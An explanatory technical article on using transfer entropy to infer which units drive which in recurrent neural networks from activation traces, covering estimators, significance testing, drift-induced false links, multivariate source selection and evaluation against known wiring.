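# Transfer entropy as a way to map which units drive which in a recurrent neural network without reading its weights

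## Transfer entropy and the graph it is meant to recover

Transfer entropy is a statistic from information theory that measures how much the past of one time series, the source, helps to predict the next value of another, the target, beyond what the target's own past allows. Thomas Schreiber introduced it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), and neuroscientists soon began using it to work out from recordings which neurons or brain regions drive which others.

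The same calculation applies to a recurrent neural network, an artificial network whose units feed their outputs back into one another at every time step. Recording every unit's activity and computing transfer entropy for every ordered pair gives a directed graph of apparent influence without reading the network's weights. It is harder to determine whether that graph matches the real pattern of influence, and the answer depends partly on how one defines the real pattern.

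### Units, weights and activation traces

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward from each step to the next. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, a paper on recurrent layers for language models, write the most basic non-linear version as

h(t) = tanh( W h(t−1) + x(t) )

Here h(t) is a list of d numbers, the state of the network at time t. The input at that step is x(t), and W is a table of d × d numbers that stay fixed once training ends. The function tanh squashes every result into the range from −1 to 1. Written out for element i alone, the rule is

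hᵢ(t) = tanh( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + xᵢ(t) )

Each element of the network is a *unit*, and the activity of unit i at time step t is a single number, hᵢ(t). The *weight* wᵢⱼ sets how strongly the output of unit j feeds into unit i. The *activation trace* of unit i is the sequence hᵢ(1), hᵢ(2), hᵢ(3), … recorded while the network runs. A network of 500 units that runs for 10,000 steps yields 500 traces of 10,000 numbers each, and 249,500 ordered pairs of units to test.

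Language models are using recurrent layers again, and Mishra and colleagues note that production models interleave them with attention, the core mechanism of transformers. *ParaRNN* (2025) reports that even classical non-linear recurrent networks can perform competitively with modern architectures when trained at scale. To make that training practical, ParaRNN restricts W to its diagonal, which Mishra and colleagues point out removes all mixing between units. Each unit in such a layer receives recurrent input only from its own past, so any link that transfer entropy finds between two of the layer's units must come from something other than a recurrent connection between them, such as a shared input or a route through other layers.

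### Measuring information in bits

The definition of transfer entropy rests on a few older quantities. The *entropy* of a variable X is the average number of bits needed to encode its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. *Conditional entropy*, H(X | Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

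*Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty that one variable brings about the other:

I(X ; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Swapping X and Y leaves it unchanged, so it has no direction.

*Conditional mutual information* asks the same question of someone who already knows a third variable Z:

I(X ; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

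Suppose two units only copy the same input, each with its own independent noise. Their mutual information is positive because the state of one helps predict the state of the other. Once the input is known, neither state gives any further information about the other, so their mutual information conditional on the input is zero.

### Schreiber's definition

Schreiber's complaint about mutual information was that it contains neither direction nor dynamics. Delaying one of the two series by a step gives it a direction of sorts, but the delayed version still counts information that the two series share only because of a common history or a common input. His remedy was to condition on the target's past:

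TE(X→Y) = I( Y(t+1) ; past of X | past of Y )

or, as a difference of two uncertainties,

TE(X→Y) = H( Y(t+1) | past of Y ) − H( Y(t+1) | past of Y, past of X )

The first term is the uncertainty about the target's next value given only the target's past. The second is the uncertainty given the pasts of both the target and the source. If the source's past adds no information, the terms are equal and transfer entropy is zero.

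Transfer entropy has a direction because it relates the past of one series to the future of the other and discounts only the target's history. Exchanging X and Y changes both the future being predicted and the history being discounted, so the two results generally differ.

Computing transfer entropy requires choosing how many past steps to include. Schreiber allows k steps of the target's history and l steps of the source's, and usually prefers l = 1 to keep the computation manageable. The target's history matters more, and Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, explain that k should in principle go to infinity, since otherwise information from the target's own older past can be mistaken for transfer from the source.

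Schreiber's simulations show the effect of this conditioning. He built a lattice of 100 simple chaotic maps in which each site influences only the next one along, and varied the strength of the coupling. At a strength of about 0.18, the lattice settled into a pattern that repeats every two steps. Mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, because the state of one site reveals the state of the other. Transfer entropy was zero, because each site's last value already determines its next one and the neighbour adds no further information. At every coupling strength he tried, transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling remained consistent with zero.

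In a simpler lattice of the same kind, with two states per site, transfer entropy did better than delayed mutual information, which was exactly zero although the sites were coupled. Transfer entropy was positive, at roughly 0.86 ε² bits for a weak coupling ε. Halving a weak coupling therefore quarters the transfer entropy, so weak links produce very small values, and an analyst needs a lot of data and a significance test to tell them from chance.

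An artificial network's update rule contains no randomness, so any uncertainty comes from what the pair under study leaves out, namely the input and all the other units. If the pair leaves out nothing that matters, the coupling is deterministic, and Schreiber notes that for continuous values the transfer entropy then grows without limit as the measurement resolution becomes finer.

One extension is important for networks. If a third variable Z may be driving both series, and someone has recorded it, the analyst can add it to the condition:

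TE(X→Y | Z) = I( Y(t+1) ; past of X | past of Y, Z )

This is *conditional transfer entropy*, which Schreiber suggested for cases where a common driving force is known. In a network, Z may be another unit, a set of units, or the average activity of all units, which matters when many units rise and fall together.

### A worked example

Let X be a fair coin, tossed afresh at each step. Let Y be a noisy copy of X one step later, so that Y(t+1) equals X(t) with probability 0.9 and is the opposite otherwise.

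Take the direction from X to Y first. Y's own past consists of noisy copies of earlier tosses, which are no guide to the latest one, so an observer who has watched only Y faces the full 1 bit of uncertainty. An observer who also knows X(t) is unsure only about the copying error, and that uncertainty is

H(0.1) = 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

The difference is TE(X→Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits.

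In the other direction, the next toss of X is independent of everything that came before. The observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about it with or without Y's past, so TE(Y→X) = 0. Y's trace contains information only about X's past tosses, which X's own trace already records.

Suppose X instead alternates strictly between 0 and 1, while Y still copies it at every step with the same reliability. With a single step of target history, Y's last value predicts its next one fairly well (it flips 82% of the time), and the transfer entropy falls to 0.21 bits. With a long history, an observer can infer the alternation from Y's past alone, despite the copying errors, and the transfer entropy approaches zero. Transfer entropy therefore depends on the source signal and the chosen history length as well as on the connection.

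### Three graphs that are easy to confuse

The *wiring graph* has an arrow from unit j to unit i wherever the weight wᵢⱼ is nonzero, so anyone with the weights can read it directly. The *influence graph* has an arrow from j to i wherever altering j changes what i does. Establishing it requires an *intervention*, which means setting or silencing a unit and observing what follows. The *inferred graph* is what we infer from activation traces using transfer entropy or a similar method.

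For one step of the basic network, calculus gives the exact relation between wiring and influence. A small change in unit j alters unit i at the next step by that change multiplied by

wᵢⱼ × ( 1 − hᵢ(t)² )

The second factor is close to 1 when unit i is near zero, and close to 0 when unit i is saturated, with a value near 1 or −1. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the source moves across its whole range, from −1 to 1. If the target's other inputs sum to zero, the target moves from −0.46 to 0.46. If they sum to 5, it moves only from 0.9998 to 0.99997. The source has almost no influence in the second case, even though the weight is the same.

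Gates have a similar effect. A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a common design in which each unit computes a candidate value and then moves only part of the way towards it. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write its update as

h(t) = (1 − z) h(t−1) + z × candidate

where z is a gate between 0 and 1. With z at 0.01 the unit keeps 99% of its old value, and whatever arrives through the weights into the candidate hardly matters (a source can still act by way of the gate itself).

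Trained networks do show this kind of gap. Karpathy and colleagues trained recurrent networks on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel source code, and counted how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the first layer of their GRU, the counts suggested that the layer barely used its previous hidden state. The wiring graph includes all of that layer's recurrent weights, but on this evidence many of them contribute little to the influence graph.

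The influence graph thus depends on both the network and its inputs, so an arrow can be present for one kind of input and absent for another. It also depends on the number of time steps considered. Over one step, a unit can affect only the units to which it has a weight. Over two steps, it can also act through an intermediary, so the influence graph may include arrows that the wiring graph lacks.

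The influence graph is a more reasonable target than the wiring, because a connection that never changes anything leaves nothing in the traces to find. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) made this choice when they tested transfer entropy on small evolved circuits of logic gates. They built their reference map from both the connections and the logic of each gate. In their simplest case, a gate with two inputs copies one and ignores the other. With random inputs, transfer entropy is 1 bit from the copied input and 0 bits from the ignored one, which matches the influence graph but not the wiring. For some other gates, transfer entropy misses influence that exists.

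Lizier and Prokopenko distinguish how much knowing the source's state helps to predict the target from how much changing the source's state would alter the target. Transfer entropy measures the first, but the influence graph is about the second. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people still routinely describe transfer entropy as a measure of causality, although a driver common to both series can produce transfer entropy between them.

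Neuroscientists call the pattern of directed influence "effective connectivity", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Ito, Hansen and colleagues (2011), in *Extending Transfer Entropy Improves Identification of Effective Connectivity*, define an effective connection as one where a neuron's past improves the prediction of another neuron. Under that definition, a correctly estimated transfer entropy cannot be wrong about effective connectivity, because it measures exactly that improvement. *Dynamic Effective Connectivity of Inter-Areal Brain Circuits* acknowledges a debate over whether transfer entropy measures effective connectivity or belongs in a weaker category such as directed functional connectivity, and argues for the stronger reading. Distinguishing the influence graph from the inferred graph keeps the definition from deciding whether the two match, which only an experiment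 can show.

### Reading activity without reading weights

Transfer entropy is *weight-free* in that it is computed only from activation traces. The analyst doesn't need to know W or the update rule, or to alter the network. But the analyst does need access to the activations of individual units, which a record of the network's inputs and outputs doesn't contain.

Outside evaluators of AI models are one group that might have activation traces but no weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into levels. The middle level, "grey-box" access, includes the activations of inner neurons, and a developer can offer some such access through a programming interface while keeping the parameters on its own servers. A weight-free method is well suited to this setting. However, according to *Frontier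 AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations still use black-box access, so evaluators see neither weights nor activations and cannot compute transfer entropy between units.

Investigators of an AI incident could also lack the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) considers a company that deploys another firm's model and, after an incident, has the serving logs, the prompts and the records of tool calls. The paper also calls this "grey-box" access, but its list of artifacts doesn't include activations. The company could use transfer entropy on the model's units only if somebody had arranged to record their activations before the incident.

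The line between activity and weights is also less firm than these access levels suggest. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients may let an evaluator reconstruct parameters, possibly even weights. For the basic recurrent network it is easy to see how. Undoing the tanh in the update rule gives

artanh( hᵢ(t) ) − xᵢ(t) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ(t−1)

which is a linear equation in the unknown weights. Someone with exact recordings of all 500 units and their inputs needs only 500 sufficiently varied steps to solve for every weight in the network. With data that good, and a known update rule, there is little reason to settle for transfer entropy as a route to the wiring. The case for it is stronger when the rule is unknown, the recordings are noisy, or some units and inputs are missing. Unfortunately, missing units and inputs are also possible common drivers that nobody can condition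 on.

Brain research is normally in that position, and the practice of drawing such graphs began there. In *TRENTOOL*, a 2011 paper on software for this purpose, Lindner, Vicente and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who took an improvement in prediction as a sign of causal interaction. The economist Clive Granger made this a practical test by assuming that the series depend on one another linearly. Schreiber's version drops that assumption but requires estimating whole probability distributions. His examples were lattices of maps and the heart and breathing rates of a sleeping patient. For the patient, he cautioned that both signals might be responding to a common external trigger.

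Neuroscientists had good reasons to want a measure of this kind. A brain generates much of its own activity, and Lindner and colleagues point out that this activity is extremely difficult to manipulate deliberately, which often rules out the ordinary experimental test of causation. The form of the interactions is usually unknown as well. In *Transfer entropy*, Vicente, Wibral and colleagues (2010) used simulations and magnetic recordings of human brain activity to show that the measure detects non-linear interactions better than the model-based methods then in use. Recordings were also improving, and by 2011 Ito and colleagues could describe experiments that followed hundreds of closely spaced neurons for hours, with no comparable map of the synapses between them. They added that a wiring diagram would not have been enough, because physical connections determine where activity could flow,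 and they wanted to know where it typically does.

Most of these obstacles do not arise in an artificial network. Its owner can read every weight, hold any unit at a chosen value and run the same input again. This access weakens the practical case for transfer entropy when the owner is the one studying the network, but it also lets them check an inferred graph against the true one, which is rarely possible for a living brain.

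## From activation traces to a graph, step by step

Drawing an inferred graph takes eight steps:

1. Record the activation trace of every unit.
2. Check that the traces are stationary, meaning that their statistics stay the same throughout the recording.
3. Choose how many past steps of the target and the source to include.
4. Estimate transfer entropy for every ordered pair of units.
5. Repeat the estimates on surrogate data, which are traces altered to destroy any link from source to target.
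6. Correct for the number of tests.
7. Set a threshold and discard the pairs that fall below it.
8. Draw an arrow for each pair that remains.

### Preparing the traces

The analyst first chooses an input to run the network on. The influence graph changes with the input, so this choice limits which links can appear. Discarding the first steps of each run is sensible, because a recurrent network usually starts with all its units at zero and takes time to reach its ordinary range of activity.

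Stationarity matters because the usual estimators pool all the time steps as if they came from the same distribution. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test can reject the hypothesis that a series is a random walk, while the KPSS test can reject the hypothesis that it is stationary. KPSS is often more useful here. Papadopoulos and Psannis ran both tests on the action records of simulated agents whose behaviour drifted as they learned. The Dickey–Fuller test rejected a random walk for every full-length series, which was correct but didn't reveal the drift. KPSS rejected stationarity for all of them.

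The analyst next chooses how many past steps of the source and target to include. In the basic recurrent network, a weight acts after exactly one step, so one step of source history is enough when looking for direct connections. The target's history should be long, but every added step makes the estimate harder. For example, if the analyst sorts activity into eight levels, then three steps of target history, one step of source history and the target's next value have 8⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. A recording of 10,000 steps cannot contain them all.

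*Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that uses the data to select each target's history. It starts with no past values, repeatedly adds the past value of the target that most reduces the uncertainty about its next value, and stops when the best remaining candidate makes no significant difference. The chosen steps need not be consecutive, so a target's history might consist of its values one, two and seven steps back.

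### Estimators and their errors

The definition of transfer entropy assumes that the probabilities are known, but an analyst must estimate them from a finite recording, and each estimation method produces different errors.

Binning is the simplest method. It sorts activity into a few levels, counts how often each combination occurs and treats the frequencies as probabilities. Random unevenness in the counts looks like dependence, so the estimates are too high. For an unconnected pair with b levels, one step of history for each unit and T time steps, the average spurious value is about

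b (b − 1)² / (2T) nats

where a nat is 1.44 bits. With 10,000 steps this comes to 0.00014 bits for two levels and 0.028 bits for eight. Using few levels keeps the bias small but can hide real influence, since two levels record only whether a unit is high or low.

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins. The best known is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. Each time step becomes a point whose coordinates are the target's next value, the target's past and the source's past. For each point, the method finds the distance to its K-th nearest neighbour, with K often set to 4. It then counts how many other points lie within that distance when it looks at only some of the coordinates, and combines the counts:

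TE(X→Y) = ψ(K) + average of [ ψ(n₁ + 1) − ψ(n₂ + 1) − ψ(n₃ + 1) ] nats

Here n₁ is the number of neighbours in the target's past alone, n₂ the number in the target's past and next value, and n₃ the number in the pasts of both target and source. ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. A small K gives noisy estimates, while a large K blurs detail. The estimates also get worse as the histories get longer, because even the nearest neighbour is far away in a space with many dimensions.

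If the activity follows a joint Gaussian (normal) distribution, there is a much cheaper route. The analyst fits two linear regressions to the target's next value, one using only the target's past and the other using the source's past as well. Then

TE(X→Y) = ½ ln( error variance without the source / error variance with the source ) nats

If adding the source cuts the error variance by 10%, transfer entropy is ½ ln(1/0.9) = 0.053 nats, or 0.076 bits. Granger causality is the same logarithm without the ½. Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in 2009 that the two measures are equivalent for Gaussian variables, so a Granger analysis of Gaussian traces gives twice the transfer entropy.

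The factor of two also holds approximately for trains of brief pulses such as neural spikes, which are far from Gaussian. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Quantitative relations among causality measures with applications to nonlinear pulse-output network reconstruction* for histories shorter than the gap between pulses. For these signals, transfer entropy is also close to half the sum of the squared delayed correlations, which are very quick to compute.

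For the continuous activity of an artificial unit, the Gaussian formula can miss non-linear influence completely. Suppose the target's next value is x(t)² plus a little noise, where x is the source's activity and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Including x doesn't improve a linear regression's prediction, so the formula gives zero even though the source almost determines the target.

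### Neural estimators

Recent estimators train a neural network to do the work. Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter (2025), in *TREET*, use two transformers, one that receives the target's past and one that receives the source's values as well. Each learns to give high scores to the target's real next values and low scores to random substitutes. How well a transformer can separate the two gives an estimate of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

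D(P‖Q) = maximum over f of { E_P[ f ] − ln E_Q[ e^f ] }

f is the score, P is the distribution of the real data, and Q is the distribution of the data with substitutes. Transfer entropy is the second transformer's divergence minus the first's.

TREET is attractive because it can handle long histories. Luxembourg and colleagues tested it on a simulated system in which only the last step matters, so the true transfer entropy is the same for every history length. With one step of history, it performed about as well as two older estimators. The older estimators performed worse as the history grew, but TREET still worked with 99 steps.

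TREET's definition includes the source's present value as well as its past. Units in a recurrent layer update simultaneously, so none can influence another within a single step, but with the present value included, an input that reaches two units at once would count as transfer between them. Shifting the source trace by one step avoids this problem.

*TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It adds noise to the target's next value and trains the network to estimate the direction in which the noisy value becomes more probable. The network makes this estimate once with the source's past and once without it. The average squared difference between the two estimates, weighted and summed over all noise levels, gives the transfer entropy, which is zero if the source adds no information. This version of the estimator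 cannot produce a negative value, but subtracting two separately trained estimates can.

That mattered in their tests, most of which used 10,000 time steps from simulated systems with known transfer entropy. When they padded both series with irrelevant noise dimensions, TENDE remained stable, while TREET's estimates varied widely and became negative, and those from Tigramite, a package for causal discovery, stayed near zero. This is compatible with the earlier result for TREET, because Luxembourg and colleagues lengthened the history, while Galeano Muñoz and colleagues added dimensions. But each group found its own method to be the best, on test systems it had chosen.

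Galeano Muñoz and colleagues also reanalysed the sleeping patient's heart and breathing rates that Schreiber had used. TENDE and TREET both found more transfer from breathing to heart than in reverse, though TREET's error bars were much larger. Tigramite's values were orders of magnitude smaller. Comparing values from different estimators is therefore unsafe.

Computing time is a more basic obstacle to using these methods on whole networks. Training a separate estimator for each ordered pair of units takes 9,900 runs for 100 units. If each run took a minute, the full set would take a week. For 1,000 units it would take almost two years, not counting any surrogate tests.

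### A comparison of estimators in 2026

Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *Torus Graphs for Large Scale Neural Phase Analysis*, compared several estimators on the simpler task of finding the direction of a link. Their data were phases, the angles that show where an oscillating signal is in its cycle. In each simulated pair, one series influenced the other over ten time steps, with no influence in return. An estimator succeeded if its value was positive in the true direction and larger than in the reverse direction. They repeated this on 150 random systems for every recording length.

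The team compared its method, an autoregressive torus graph, with two nearest-neighbour estimators, a kernel estimator (which smooths the data instead of binning them) and a Granger test. The torus graph predicts each angle from earlier angles and measures how much the source improves predictions on data held back from training. It identified the true direction more reliably than the other methods.

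The comparison favored Goffinet and colleagues' method, though, because they generated the data from the same family of models that it fits. They also gave the competitors only the cosine of each angle, which is the same for an angle and its negative. The result is good evidence that a model matched to the data beats a general-purpose estimator, but weak evidence about how the general-purpose estimators rank. For a tanh network, a matched model would be a regression based on the artanh equation given earlier, which requires knowing the update rule.

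### Testing thousands of pairs

Transfer entropy estimates are rarely exactly zero, so the analyst needs to know how large a value chance alone would produce. The usual method is to shuffle the source's trace in time and recompute transfer entropy, repeating this perhaps 200 times. The p-value is the share of all estimates, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. A 5% test accepts the link if the p-value is at most 0.05.

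On average, one unconnected pair in twenty passes such a test. With thousands of pairs, that is a lot of false arrows:

| | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| Expected false links at 5%, if no real links exist | 495 | 49,950 |
| Estimates needed with 200 surrogates per pair | about 2 million | about 201 million |
| Bonferroni threshold for p | 0.000005 | 0.00000005 |
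| Surrogates per pair needed to reach that threshold | about 198,000 | about 20 million |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false link in the whole graph below 5%. But S surrogates cannot yield a p-value smaller than 1/(S + 1). Papadopoulos and Psannis reached this limit with only 20 pairs of agents. The correction required a p-value of 0.0025, but their 200 surrogates could not yield one below about 0.005, so they reported those links without a correction.

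Other ways to control the errors take less computation. For some estimators, including the Gaussian formula, the distribution of chance values is known from theory, so the analyst can skip the surrogates. The analyst can also control the false discovery rate, which means accepting that a fixed share of the reported links will be false. Novelli and colleagues use a maximum-statistic test. After their algorithm picks the best of several hundred candidate sources, they compare that source's value with the highest value among the candidates' surrogates. This comparison is fair because the largest of several hundred chance values is much larger than a typical one.

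Surrogates also fail when a trace never changes. Shuffling a constant series returns the same series, so every surrogate matches the original and the p-value is always 1. A unit that stays saturated throughout the recording therefore never has an arrow to or from it. Papadopoulos and Psannis left out pairs that included such a unit when they counted correct rejections, because no test could have flagged them.

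### Why shuffling fails when activity drifts

Shuffling has a worse problem with traces that are not stationary, and Papadopoulos and Psannis measured how bad it can be in their main experiment. They trained agents on two games, a public goods game and a coordination race, for 12,000 rounds. In each round an agent chose between two actions. At first it chose at random, and the share of random choices then fell steadily, reaching 2% by round 7,823. They then paired agents that came from separate runs and had never interacted, so the true influence was zero. They tested 2,000 such pairs per game, with 200 surrogates each. A sound 5% test should have flagged about 100 pairs per game.

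| Treatment | Public goods game | Coordination race |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the source over the whole recording | 100% | 99.95% |
| Shift the source in time, wrapping the end round to the start | 100% | 98.2% |
| Discard the first 8,000 rounds, then shuffle | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Condition on the stage of training, and shuffle within blocks | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle only within 32 blocks of 375 rounds | 5.25% | 5.5% |

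The false links arise because both agents change during training. One agent's latest action carries information about how far training has progressed, and therefore about how the other agent is behaving. Pooling all the rounds makes their actions statistically dependent, even though neither agent affects the other. Shuffling the source over the whole recording removes this dependence from the surrogates, so the original transfer entropy is higher than theirs. Shifting the source in time has the same effect because it pairs early rounds with late ones. Shuffling within short blocks works better because the surrogates keep the slow drift and lose only the moment-to-moment order.

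Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem. In a subset of the public goods data, the false links had a median of 0.012 bits, well within the range of the genuine links between agents that interacted. A cutoff high enough to remove every false link would also have removed 21.7% of the genuine ones. Conditioning on one or two other agents that drifted in the same way did not help either, as the test still flagged all 2,000 pairs.

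A test that rarely gives false alarms could also be missing real links, so the researchers planted some. They made the target copy the source's previous action 4% of the time. In the public goods game, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of these links, compared with 58% for conditioning on the stage of training. Shuffling over the whole recording flagged 100%, but it flagged just as many when there was no link.

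Shuffling within blocks can still produce false positives. Its false-positive rate rose to 9.8% in a version of the public goods game with four learning agents, and reached 31.75% in a simulation where the drift was fast enough to matter within a block. The method can also miss a real influence that is as slow as the drift, because the surrogates preserve that influence too.

Independent sequences of coin flips, with the probability of heads falling from 0.50 to 0.02, also produced false links in every pair tested, so the error doesn't depend on agents or games. A trained recurrent network has fixed weights, but its activity can still drift, for example while it processes a long document, and that drift would cause the same error.

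Another remedy, which is difficult with living brains, is to run the artificial network many times on different inputs and estimate transfer entropy across the runs separately at each time step, so that early and late steps don't mix. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried this with 50 runs in one game and 30 in the other, and it flagged only 3 of 60 unconnected pairs. Sixty pairs are too few to rank this remedy against the others. Their method required many runs because each pair of agents needed its own set, but in a recurrent network one set of runs, with every unit recorded, serves all the pairs.

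### Choosing sources together

Testing units in pairs produces some false arrows, even if every test is perfect. If unit A drives B and B drives C, then A's past helps to predict C, so a pairwise graph can include an arrow from A to C. *IDTxl* (2018), which introduced the free software in which Novelli and colleagues later built their algorithm, reported that most applications of transfer entropy still tested one pair at a time. Until the mid-2010s, part of the reason was the available software. *JIDT* (2014), which introduced another package, noted that the most mature toolbox for transfer entropy did not yet offer a conditional version.

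Conditioning on all the other units at once would address this, but it needs far too much data. With 100 units, two activity levels and a single step of history, the units' past states and the target's next state can combine in 2¹⁰¹ ways, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. The Gaussian formula needs less data. A regression on five past values of each of 100 units has 500 coefficients, which 10,000 time steps are enough to estimate. With 1,000 units and ten past values each, there are as many coefficients as time steps. The regression then fits the recording perfectly whether or not the source is included, so the ratio of the two errors is meaningless.

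Conditioning on all the other units can also hide real links. If two units have nearly identical activity and one of them drives the target, each adds almost no information about the target once the other is known, so both can end up with a transfer entropy near zero. A compromise that takes less computation is to condition on a single summary, such as the average activity of all units.

Multivariate selection instead looks for a small set of sources that together account for the target. The algorithm of Novelli and colleagues treats each target in turn:

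1. Choose the useful values from the target's own past, as described earlier.
2. For every past value of every other unit, compute its transfer entropy to the target, conditional on everything chosen so far. Add the largest if it passes the maximum-statistic test, and repeat until none passes.
3. Retest each chosen source with all the others held known. Remove the weakest if it is no longer significant, and repeat.
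4. Test the remaining sources together, and draw an arrow from each of them if the whole set passes.

In the chain from A to B to C, the search for C's drivers would normally choose B first. Once B is known, A adds no information about C, so the graph has no arrow from A to C.

The third step, pruning, corrects mistakes made early in the search. Suppose A drives three units and all three drive C. A's past may predict C better than any one of the three does, so the search picks A first. Once the search has added all three units, A's past no longer improves the prediction, and pruning removes A.

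Adding sources one at a time may not find the best set, because it can overlook two sources that are informative only in combination. But checking every set is impossible, because 99 possible sources with five past values each give about 10¹⁴⁹ sets.

The step-by-step search still takes a lot of computation. A single round with 495 candidates and 200 surrogates requires about 99,000 estimates for each target. Novelli and colleagues managed this by analysing the targets in parallel on computing clusters and graphics processors. Their tests achieved high accuracy with up to 100 units and 10,000 time steps, whereas the earlier tests they list had used at most 10 units and 512 steps.

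Optimal causation entropy is a closely related method that adds sources in a forward pass and prunes them in a backward pass. *CausationEntropy* (Slote, Fish and Bollt, 2026) describes a Python package for it with Gaussian, nearest-neighbour, kernel and Poisson estimators. By default, each pass uses 200 shuffles and tests at the 5% significance level. The output lists every arrow with its time lag, p-value and estimated strength. In the paper's demonstration, the package recovered the correct graph of five linearly coupled units from simulated data, a far easier problem than mapping a trained network with hundreds of units.

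Goffinet and colleagues reduce the computation needed by fitting one model that predicts every channel from the history of all channels. To measure one source's contribution, they replace its history with plausible values inferred from the other channels instead of fitting a new model without that source. In their simulations, each run took less than an hour, while a standard multivariate Granger analysis exceeded a 30-hour limit with more than 64 channels.

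### Scoring the graph against known wiring

When the true wiring is available, three ratios describe how well the inferred graph matches it:

- *True positive rate*, or recall: the share of real links that the graph includes.
- *False positive rate*: the share of unconnected pairs that wrongly receive an arrow.
- *Precision*: the share of arrows in the graph that are real links.

All three depend on the threshold. A looser threshold finds more real links but also lets in more false ones. The *ROC curve* shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen real link has a higher transfer entropy than a randomly chosen unconnected pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

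The AUC can be high even when most of the links in a graph are false. In a network of 1,000 units where 1% of the ordered pairs are connected, there are 9,990 real links and 989,010 unconnected pairs. Suppose that at some threshold a method accepts 90% of the real links and 5% of the unconnected pairs. If the values in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC is 0.98. But the graph contains 8,991 real links and about 49,450 false ones, so its precision is only 15%.

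If half of all pairs were connected, the same two rates would give a precision of 95%, and the AUC would still be 0.98. Precision depends on the ratio of unconnected pairs to real links, but the ROC curve and the area under it do not. Novelli and colleagues report precision and recall, while Goffinet and colleagues score their multivariate comparison by AUC. A reader who has only an AUC also needs to know the density of the wiring and the analyst's threshold to work out how many of the inferred links are real.

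## When transfer entropy matches influence in theory, and when it does not

With an infinitely long recording and a perfect estimator, chance would produce no false links. A pairwise graph could still include false links and miss real ones because of what transfer entropy measures. Conditional transfer entropy can recover the exact graph, but only under certain conditions.

### Conditions for a correct graph

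Sun, Taylor and Bollt (2014), in *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy*, proved the main result. In their networks, each unit's next state depends on the present states of certain units, called its parents, and on a random term of its own. They made three assumptions:

- The network's next state depends only on its present state, by a rule that never changes.
- For an observer who knows the states of a target's parents, no other unit adds information about the target's next state.
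- Each parent makes a difference to the prediction of the target, whichever other parents the observer already knows.

If the analyst conditions on a set of units that includes all the target's parents, the transfer entropy from every unit outside the set is zero. If the set leaves out a parent, the transfer entropy from that parent is positive. Testing each unit while conditioning on all the others therefore finds every parent and no false links.

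In practice, several things have to be true of the recording as well as of the network. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series, discuss most of them. An artificial network can satisfy more of them than a brain recording can:

| Condition | Artificial network | Brain recording |
|---|---|---|
| The recording includes every common cause | Yes, if the analyst saves the input and the whole internal state | No, because most neurons go unrecorded |
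| No unit affects another within a single time step | True within a layer, but not between stacked layers | Often false when the recording is slow |
| The sampling is fast enough | Yes, if the analyst saves every step | Only with fast electrical recordings |
| The history is long enough | One step is enough if the analyst records the full state | Unknown, because delays differ between connections |
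| No influences cancel exactly | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Even in software, an analyst can easily record too little of a network's state. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), each unit has an internal cell value as well as the output it sends to other units. Saving only the outputs omits half of the state, and the omitted cell values can be a common cause.

Stacked layers break the rule about single time steps, because the lower layer's output at step t feeds the upper layer at the same step. Transfer entropy leaves out this same-step dependence, as *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) explains. The link may still show up through later steps, but *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) notes that transfer entropy does not identify it as instantaneous. The analyst can fix this by shifting the lower layer's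 traces by one step, which requires knowing the order of the layers but not their weights.

Saving only some of the steps can hide real links and produce an arrow between units that aren't directly connected. Suppose A drives B and B drives C, each with a delay of one step, and A takes a fresh random value at every step. In a recording of every second step, B's value reflects a value of A that the analyst didn't save, so the link from A to B disappears. The link from B to C disappears for the same reason. But C's value still reflects A's value from two steps earlier, which was saved, so the inferred graph has one arrow, from A to C, and neither of the real links.

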